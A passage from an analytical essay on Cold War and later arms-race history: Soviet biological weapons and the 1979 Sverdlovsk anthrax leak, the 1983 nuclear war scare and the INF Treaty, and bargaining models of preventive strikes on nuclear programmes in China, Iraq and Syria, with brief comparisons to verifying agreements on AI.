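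It is uncertain how much the deception mattered, and Leitenberg has given more than one answer. In their book, he and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. They also write that it may have led to the huge expansion of work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded, after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims can be true if the deception influenced which germs the Soviets worked on but not whether they violated the treaty.

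He notes that the Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. That is weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971, since the officials who wrote those papers had other problems to discuss. It is more telling that the programme continued for two decades even though Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where the supposed work could be going on.

Other American actions encouraged suspicion. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme claimed that spraying bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. In 1975 a congressional investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's ban. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. The Soviet decision came four years before the CIA's stock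 became public, so the stock can't explain it, but the news could have convinced Soviet officials that they had been right.

The Soviet Union started its biological weapons programme in 1928. By Leitenberg's account, no other country had one then and neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy, so the programme did not begin with fear of the United States. He attributes its survival after 1972 to a small group of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the commission that ran military industry. The expansion brought their institutions new plants and a new field of research, whether or not the Americans were cheating. Secrecy also protected them from anyone who might have asked for evidence. Even Politburo members could not rely on what they heard, because military officials habitually lied to them.

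Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to attack with them. The belief that the United States was cheating probably made the programme easier to justify. The case that this belief caused the programme to expand is much weaker, and there is little evidence that Soviet leaders thought American biological weapons threatened their country's existence.

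### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed the deaths that followed on contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. They began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors. (Emery-Xu and colleagues misdate the accident to April 1982 and say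 that it killed over 100 people.)

The researchers then worked out where the patients had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. They could place 66 of the 77, and 60 of these were in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres south from the compound to the edge of the city. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. The wind blew along that line for most of 2 April, but seldom during the rest of the month. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes in the strip, and those classes began on the morning of 2 April. The first patients fell ill two days later.

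Meselson and colleagues estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram in total. They could not determine what the staff had been doing or why the spores escaped. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system and noticed soon afterwards. His account is plausible but unconfirmed, and Biopreparat did not run the site where the accident happened.

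Alibekov also claimed that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence. At a ceramics factory nearly 3 kilometres downwind, between 1 and 2 per cent of the workers fell ill. If 2 per cent of Sverdlovsk's population had fallen ill, there would have been about 24,000 cases.

### How secrecy made the accident worse

Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that the military did not tell even local health authorities what had happened. Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless doctors promptly give the right antibiotics. Laboratory tests in the city identified the disease on 11 April, nine days after the release. At least 21 of the victims had died by the end of that day, according to dates that Meselson and colleagues collected.

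Officials then gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. They also burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, which did not help people who had already inhaled spores. If Alibekov was right about how quickly the staff noticed the missing filter, the military could have warned doctors before most of the victims fell ill.

It is harder to show that secrecy or haste caused the release. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Soviet biologists cited the American competition as a reason to favour performance over safety. Such pressure could well lead to careless maintenance, but without knowing what went wrong, nobody can say that it caused this release. Secrecy can sometimes make a race less intense in the formal models, but those models leave out its effect on what people learn from accidents. Because the Soviet government denied the leak, engineers and doctors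 elsewhere in the country could not study it.

The false story lasted for years. American agencies suspected an airborne leak from the military site, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases and 64 deaths. The death toll they gave was nearly right, but they attributed every case to infected animals or meat. Meselson and several of his later co-authors found this explanation plausible but wanted more evidence. They did not begin work in Sverdlovsk until June 1992. By then, officials at the compound had said that they had been developing a vaccine in 1979, which the Convention would have allowed.

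### Denial and admission

Western governments had no right to inspect, so their firm information came from the director of a major Soviet biological weapons laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The following March the United States and Britain jointly asked Moscow to end the programme, and their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as 15 times over the next year or so. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg reports that Politburo papers show he knew it did. At the time, however, Gorbachev was also losing control of his country and depended on hardliners for support.

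In 1992, under American pressure, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme and that it had continued until that March. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the anthrax outbreak there in 1979. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying of the outbreak that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". A few months later the head of his own disarmament committee publicly doubted this explanation.

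Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme but left the officials who ran it in their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and in 2014 the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders. By then Russia was again officially denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme.

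### What American restraint cost

Nixon's restraint did not lead the Soviet Union to stop its programme. The case is a poor test of whether restraint can ever lead a rival to stop, because Soviet officials had no way to check Nixon's promise and American agents were telling them it was false. Inspections of American laboratories could have resolved sincere Soviet doubts, but they would not have removed the interests of the Soviet institutions that gained from the programme. Countering those interests would have required inspections on the Soviet side too. Proposals to verify agreements on AI face similar problems.

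A common reply is that the United States gave up very little, because it could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The staff papers of 1969 support this. Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument against the hydrogen bomb but failed to persuade Truman. In the race models' terms, the winner's advantage was so small that stopping was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did. Nixon's decision is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would give up a weapon it thought it needed to survive.

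The risk was also low mainly for Americans. Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg reasons that the intended targets must have been in Europe and China. The United States protected its European allies by threatening nuclear retaliation, but such a threat works only if the victim can identify the attacker, and the National Security Council staff had warned that a secret germ attack might never be traced. Keeping American germ weapons would not have solved this problem, because the United States would still have needed to know whom to attack.

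## The nuclear war scare of 1983 and the arms control that followed

Nixon could give up germ weapons because the United States could still answer an attack with nuclear ones. A nuclear deterrent protects a country only if enough of its missiles, and someone able to order their launch, would survive an attack. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that new American weapons would take this protection away.

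A country that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire first, and a rival who knows this has a reason to fire even sooner. Suppose the harm to a country from nuclear war is 60 if it strikes first and 100 if the enemy disarms it before it can fire, while the harm from peace is zero. The country does better to strike first if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If enough of its missiles could survive an attack to reduce the harm from waiting to 65, it would have to be about 92 per cent sure. A weapon that threatens a rival's missiles can therefore make war more likely even when nobody wants one, because the rival's leaders need less evidence of an attack before they strike.

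### What the new weapons seemed able to do

NATO planned to start deploying 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany in late 1983, partly in answer to the SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union had aimed at Western Europe. Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, told a West German politician that a Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. Missiles fired from the United States took thirty minutes, according to the record described by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The 108 missiles were too few to destroy the roughly 1,400 Soviet missile silos, but they might kill Soviet leaders before those leaders could order retaliation. The United States said the Pershing II could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officials claimed it could.

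In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find a shield against ballistic missiles. Such a shield would protect its owner much better if the owner attacked first. Suppose it can stop 100 warheads. It is almost useless against an attack by 1,000, but if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of them, the shield can stop the remaining 100, and the victim cannot retaliate.

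The historian Simon Miles explains in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet planners expected accurate new American missiles to destroy most of their arsenal and SDI to intercept the rest. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his American counterpart that the threat was "clear almost to the point of being primitive". Reagan thought of SDI as protection, but an observer could not distinguish it from a shield meant to support a first strike, so it made the security dilemma worse.

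Reagan guessed in his diary that SDI might take twenty years or more, so it was not an immediate threat in 1983. Most of the evidence suggests that Soviet leaders feared the future more than the present. In 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Americans were unwilling to start a war and wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without one. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, judged that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate clash but very nervous about the balance of power in five to ten years. Andropov may have been more frightened than his colleagues. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Andropov, as head of the KGB, had believed the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war.

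### RYaN

In the spring of 1981 Andropov, then still at the KGB, told his officers that their main task was to detect preparations for a nuclear strike in time. He had no evidence that NATO was planning one, but senior Soviet officers had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941 and were determined never to miss such a warning again. The operation became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB received money for 300 new posts to run it, according to Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog.

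In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations in the West a list of things to watch, including blood banks, civil defence shelters and the activities of church leaders, and told them to report on some of their tasks at least every two weeks. The list eventually grew to 292 indicators, one of which, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, was activity in the White House car park.

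This design was likely to produce alarming reports even in peacetime. If each indicator had a 5 per cent chance of appearing for an innocent reason in a given month, about 15 would appear every month, and an analyst who did not know the normal rate could easily see a pattern. Officers abroad also had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his station ignored the requests until it realised Moscow was serious, then sent reports that he thought might have fed the fear. Headquarters could treat such reports as independent confirmation, although its own questions had prompted them.

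The KGB also wanted to assess the evidence by computer. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a model that used 40,000 military, political and economic factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power. A rival's strength is poor evidence that it intends to attack, but people who already expected an attack could take the figure as a warning.

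Miles thinks historians have greatly exaggerated RYaN. Using East German and Czechoslovak archives, he shows that the KGB ran it from a research institute and by October 1983 had still not settled basic questions about how it would work. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, considered it a waste of time. This is strong evidence that nobody would have launched missiles because of RYaN. But much of the evidence concerns the unfinished computer system. Officers abroad had been collecting reports since February, and even an unreliable warning system can make frightened people more afraid.

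### Two alarms in September

The United States was also deliberately testing how the Soviets would react to provocation. In the spring of 1983, 40 American ships held an exercise in the Pacific, and naval aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site in the Kuril Islands. Andropov responded by ordering his forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border again.

On 1 September a South Korean airliner, KAL 007, strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi in private that everyone had been sure it was a spy plane. Andropov's order and the tension of that year probably made such a mistake more likely, but they don't fully explain it, because a Soviet fighter had also fired on a Korean airliner in 1978. According to Miles, the Politburo decided in November 1983 not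 to shoot down the next such intruder.

On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He later explained that ground radar had shown nothing and that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the alarm.

The Conversation gives a popular version of the story, in which Petrov averted a panicked retaliation by breaking protocol and not telling his superiors. In Miles's version, the General Staff in Moscow heard Petrov's judgment and accepted it immediately. Miles argues that officers who lived in constant fear of an attack would have challenged Petrov. That seems right about the officers involved that night, but the alarm was unusually easy to dismiss. A false report of 500 missiles would have been harder to dismiss.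 The satellites also gave up to 25 minutes' warning, and officers with only six minutes would have had much less time to look for a mistake.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was the last part of NATO's annual autumn exercises. From 7 to 11 November, headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. Jones and colleagues list several features that could have worried an observer, including the 19,000 American soldiers who had flown to Europe in radio silence earlier that autumn and the aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads during the exercise. Soviet officers knew that an exercise could hide a real operation, because their own army had used one as cover for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

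Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read a report of the alert on 5 November and advised his commander not to raise the American alert level in response. He learned only later that the Soviet alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In a 1989 memorandum, which the National Security Archive has posted, he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this.

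Perroots's memorandum led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, to investigate. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In a secret 1990 report, the board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It also criticised two intelligence estimates from 1984, which had stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The board thought that on a question of national survival, analysts should have set out several explanations and compared the risks of being wrong about each.

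Miles replies that the board had plenty of evidence about American beliefs but very little about those of Soviet leaders. The East German documents he cites show that Warsaw Pact officers knew the exercise's script in advance and recognised it as a rehearsal. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters. Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that Moscow feared an attack during the exercise, and he knew nothing about the military alert.

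Miles's argument from the timing of the alert is weaker than it looks. He says that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, when frightened commanders would be unlikely to relax. But according to the board's report, the Soviet air forces suspended nearly all flights until 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. The Politburo's calm is also less informative than usual, because Andropov was governing from his sickbed. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits.

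General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, gave testimony that partly supports both accounts. He told one interviewer that his commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise, and another that his unit went on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff followed events constantly. Some forces may well have prepared for an attack that few senior leaders expected. The National Security Archive, which takes the scare seriously, agrees that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. The main danger was probably that each side would react to the other's precautions. Nobody can know what Soviet commanders would have done if Perroots had advised an alert.

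Some of the fear may also have been useful to those who spread it. American defence intelligence analysts later attributed the Soviet measures mainly to a leadership struggle in which Andropov needed the army's support. Gordievsky wondered whether RYaN was partly a political ploy. But Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, eventually decided that the fear was real. "I don't think the Soviets were crying wolf," he concluded, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*

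### Perimeter

Soviet engineers had meanwhile been building Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if the leadership was dead. It entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. In a crisis the leaders could switch it on. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether contact with the General Staff had failed and whether sensors were detecting nuclear explosions. If both were true, the crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered leaving out the crew but decided against it.

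Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely. A leader with six minutes to judge a warning could switch the system on and wait, rather than fire at once because he might never get another chance. If the warning was false, no missiles would fly, and if it was true, retaliation would follow without him.

But Perimeter also gave a few officers the power to start a nuclear war by mistake, much as Eisenhower's emergency instructions had. One event could satisfy several of the system's conditions at once, which weakened them as safeguards. For example, leaders might switch the system on because of a false warning, and a nuclear weapon might then explode by accident near a command centre. The explosion could set off the sensors and cut communications, giving the crew good reason to believe that the country was under attack.

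Which effect was larger depends on how often leaders would have faced a doubtful warning and how reliable the sensors and crew were, and there is no public record from which to estimate either. Keeping Perimeter secret also wasted part of its value, because it could still calm Soviet leaders but could not deter Americans who had never heard of it. Rendall and colleagues cite Perimeter as a precedent for states that might one day let AI make launch decisions.

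### Reagan changes his mind, or his timing

On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. He had other reasons to think about nuclear war that autumn. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about the destruction of a town in Kansas, and it left him depressed. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* adds that his first briefing on the American war plans estimated that a "winnable" nuclear war would kill at least 60 million people. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. That June he read a CIA memorandum on Soviet military preparations and called the events "really scary". The National Security Archive also quotes him as concluding that Soviet leaders might be "scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted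 to discuss this with them face to face.

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser at the time, denied in 1988 that Soviet fear had changed the policy. He said Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, and that Reagan thought the Soviets were either oddly paranoid or pretending to be afraid. Reagan's diary shows he took the fear more seriously than McFarlane said. But it does not mention Able Archer, and the CIA memorandum came too late to explain the January speech. Reagan had also said in March 1983 that he wanted nuclear weapons eventually eliminated. Recognising Soviet fear probably made him more eager to talk and more careful about how he did it, without giving him a new goal.

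### Reykjavik

Reagan found a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. At their first meeting, in Geneva that November, the two agreed that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. When they met again in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. By the second day they were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons within ten years.

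Gorbachev's one condition was that the United States confine its work on SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Both positions made sense. Reagan wanted a shield in case somebody cheated after the missiles were gone, and he offered to share the technology. Gorbachev did not believe him, remarking that the Americans would not even share dairy machinery. Deep cuts would also have made a shield more threatening, so the two countries would have had to trust each other more about defence as they disarmed. In the earlier example, a shield able to stop 100 warheads was useful against an arsenal of 1,000 only after a first strike. If both countries cut their arsenals to 100, the same shield could stop the other side's entire arsenal.

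### The INF Treaty

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on medium-range missiles had to wait for one on SDI. Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, had argued publicly that an opponent could overwhelm a missile shield like SDI fairly cheaply, so the Soviet Union had little reason to delay arms cuts over it. We do not know how much his argument influenced the decision.

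Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing II and the SS-20. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Inspectors from each country checked the other's declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could visit listed sites at short notice. American inspectors also kept a permanent post outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, because it still made a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the SS-20. A complete ban made inspection easier, since finding a single banned missile would prove a violation. When Moscow accepted intrusive inspections in principle, Washington scaled back some of its own inspection demands because it wanted to protect American secrets.

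This arrangement was very different from the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was still violating when the missile inspections began. The Soviet government accepted inspectors at Votkinsk while lying about its biological weapons work at Biopreparat, so its openness about missiles was no guide to whether it was honest about other weapons.

### Did shared fear produce the agreement?

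The timing suggests that fear alone did not lead to arms control. Soviet alarm peaked in late 1983, and the immediate result was that Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks when the first Pershing IIs arrived. Andropov had already promised to answer the deployment with more Soviet missiles. The treaty came four years later, after the worst of the tension had passed.

Gorbachev's accession explains the timing much better. He faced the same American missiles as Andropov but concluded that the Soviet Union could not make itself safe by frightening the United States. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 strengthened his belief that even a small nuclear war would be disastrous. But he also needed an American president who would negotiate, and learning that the Soviets were frightened may have made Reagan more willing to do so.

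Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want calmer relations, especially after the price of oil, a major Soviet export, collapsed in 1986. But it does not explain this treaty well, because the Soviet Union had already paid for its SS-20s and scrapping them saved little money. E-International Relations also credits the European peace movements. They failed to stop the Pershing deployment, but they encouraged Reagan to propose a complete ban on such missiles in 1981, and that proposal became the basis of the treaty.

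Fear helps most in explaining the terms of the INF Treaty. Gorbachev gave up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan did, and in return he got rid of the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes. His motive was partly fear of the United States, which is different from a fear that both countries shared. Supporters of the Pershing deployment could reasonably claim that it gave NATO something to trade, although it also raised the danger in the meantime.

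The treaty also required fairly little of either side. It covered only about 4 per cent of their nuclear weapons, and both could still destroy each other after carrying it out. Fear of nuclear war had led Gorbachev and Reagan to negotiate at Reykjavik, but it was not enough to produce an agreement there when Gorbachev thought his country's deterrent was at stake and Reagan thought he would be giving up the means to protect Americans. The KGB kept producing RYaN reports until 1991.

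## Attacks on nuclear programmes, carried out and called off

A country still building its first bomb cannot answer an attack with nuclear weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union each could in 1983, so a rival who fears the bomb has a reason to attack before the bomb is finished. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 and decided against it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

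### Why a promise is not enough

Because wars kill people and destroy wealth, two governments that agree about how a war would probably end should prefer a settlement that gives each what it could expect to win without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes two main answers. The governments may hide information about themselves from each other, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a settlement. The second is the usual explanation of preventive war.

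Suppose that countries A and B both want something worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.7 today, but with probability only 0.4 once B has finished a new weapon. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can therefore expect 0.6 (0.7 − 0.1) from a war now. If A waits, B can expect 0.5 (0.6 − 0.1) from a later war and will refuse any settlement that gives it less. The best deal A can get later is therefore worth 0.5, so A attacks now.

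B loses badly from this, since it can expect only 0.2 (0.3 − 0.1) from a war today. It would rather promise A 0.6 and keep 0.4, but A knows that B would have no reason to honour the promise once it became stronger.

In this model, A attacks whenever its chance of winning will fall by more than the combined damage war would do to both sides, measured as a share of the stake's value. If both sides come to value the stake ten times as highly and a war would do the same damage as before, each side's damage falls from 0.1 to 0.01 of that value, and a much smaller shift in power is enough to cause a war. Nuclear retaliation raises this share again by making war more destructive.

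| | A's chance of winning now, and later | Cost of war to A, and to B | A's result from war now | A's best later deal | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| **Smaller shift in power** | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | No |
| **Smaller shift, stake ten times as valuable** | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.61 | Yes |
| **Original shift, B can retaliate with nuclear weapons** | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |

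Leaders who believe their nation's survival is at stake may attack over a modest change in the balance of power. This effect disappears if the war could destroy their country, because the more they value survival, the more they risk by attacking. The temptation is therefore greatest just before a rival's first bomb is ready, since after that a war could destroy their country.

B could try to buy A off while B is still weak. According to Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), B must offer at least as much as A could secure by fighting. Suppose they are dividing a yearly income and power shifts after the first year. B can hand over all of the first year's income, but A can expect at most half of each later year's. Over four years, A can get up to 2.5 years' income this way, compared with 2.4 from fighting, so peace is possible. Over ten years, A can get only 5.5, compared with 6 from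 fighting, so it attacks. Compensation works better when power shifts gradually, because A then loses little from one year to the next. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts are the shared cause of preventive wars and of pre-emptive attacks like those that both superpowers feared in 1983.

B could also choose not to build the weapon. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) points out that countries have abandoned arms programmes to avoid being attacked, and asks why they do not always do so. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, as summarised in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, argue that if A could see everything B was doing, B would know that starting the programme meant war and would not start. On this view, preventive war requires uncertainty. B may hope to finish in secret, and A may attack a programme that does not exist.

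### China, 1963–1964

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to reconstruct the American response. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy would find a nuclear China "intolerable". Kennedy's stated fear was for the American position in Asia, not for the survival of the United States.

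In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary a list of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The list included sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing of the nuclear sites and use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic", because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. He thought force was more likely to work if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

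Kennedy sought that approval in July, when he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev refused to discuss it and predicted that a bomb would make China "more restrained". He could hardly have planned an attack on another communist country without damaging his standing among the others.

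Taiwan's government was more willing. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba by American-backed exiles two years earlier. American and Taiwanese officials agreed to study the idea. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required a great many sorties, which may be why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

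This planning began before anyone had worked out in detail what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the question in October 1963 and concluded that a bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. In April 1964 he completed a second study, on whether to attack. He thought an attack would gain "perhaps four or five years", after which China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground. He also thought that American planners might not know of every target, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He accepted that a successful attack would remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's.

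George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that Johnson had underrated the danger. He argued that losing its two or three largest cities would devastate the United States far more than the same loss would devastate China, so even a small Chinese arsenal could matter once it could reach the United States. The concern was serious for the 1970s or 1980s, but an attack that delayed China by five years would not have removed it.

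On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They did not rule out joint action with the Soviet Union, according to Bundy's record of the meeting, summarised in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter to either of their countries. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

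The Soviet refusal effectively settled the question. President Johnson also wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and he was running for election as the candidate of peace. Burr and Richelson are unsure how much the election mattered, since he approved the approach to Moscow despite it. In terms of the bargaining model, Robert Johnson's studies had lowered the expected shift in power and raised the expected cost of an attack, though there is no proof that the president read them in full.

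An attack might well have missed its most important target. In July 1963 the US intelligence agencies admitted that they knew too little to judge the state of the programme, in an estimate published by the State Department as *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistakenly believed that Baotou had a reactor to make it. The bomb used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which American analysts thought was behind schedule, although it had been producing suitable material since January 1964. In late August 1964 the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year.

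Most of what Kennedy feared did not happen. China announced that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and Burr and Richelson find that the bomb did not lead to a Chinese onslaught on neighbouring countries. China later fought the Soviet Union on their border and invaded Vietnam, but it had fought in Korea and India before it had a bomb. Fears that nuclear weapons would spread were partly right, because India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but Japan never did. Burr and Richelson suggest that the Chinese bomb may have brought the United States and China closer, because Richard Nixon thought it made a new approach to China necessary.

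### Iraq, 1981

Iraq bought a research reactor called Osirak from France in the 1970s. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make bombs, and he spoke of preventing another Holocaust. If the nation's survival was at stake, even a moderate chance of an Iraqi bomb could justify a war. Israel first tried to delay the Iraqi programme through diplomatic pressure, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started operating. Israel did not consult the United States, which joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning the attack.

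Researchers still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that it set the programme back much longer than technical problems would have. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts this, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to produce plutonium.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the attack and started one in response. The attack also forced Iraq to use a harder and slower technical method, and the new programme was grossly inefficient. Even so, by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Its defeat in the Gulf War that year, and the inspections that followed, ended the programme.

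Braut-Hegghammer and INSS agree that the raid delayed Iraq's technical progress, but they disagree about what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. If he would have kept it for research, the raid created the danger it was meant to remove. If he would have turned to weapons anyway, perhaps because of his long war with Iran, the raid may have delayed him by several years. The Iraqi sources are good evidence about the programme that existed, but they cannot show what Saddam would have decided without the attack.

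### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israeli intelligence discovered that Syria was building a reactor in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. A passage quoted by the political science blog Duck of Minerva describes it as North Korean-built. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush declined. He explains in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that American intelligence was highly confident about the reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the reactor that September.

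Israel said nothing officially about the raid for more than ten years, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. The silence probably helped both governments avoid a war, since Syria's president did not have to respond to an attack that nobody had admitted. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

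There is no public evidence that Syria tried to replace the bombed reactor. This makes the raid on Syria look more successful than the one on Iraq, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made a secret programme very hard to run. Israeli officials have also credited the attack with keeping the reactor out of the hands of Islamic State, which later captured the area.

### Iran, 2025–2026

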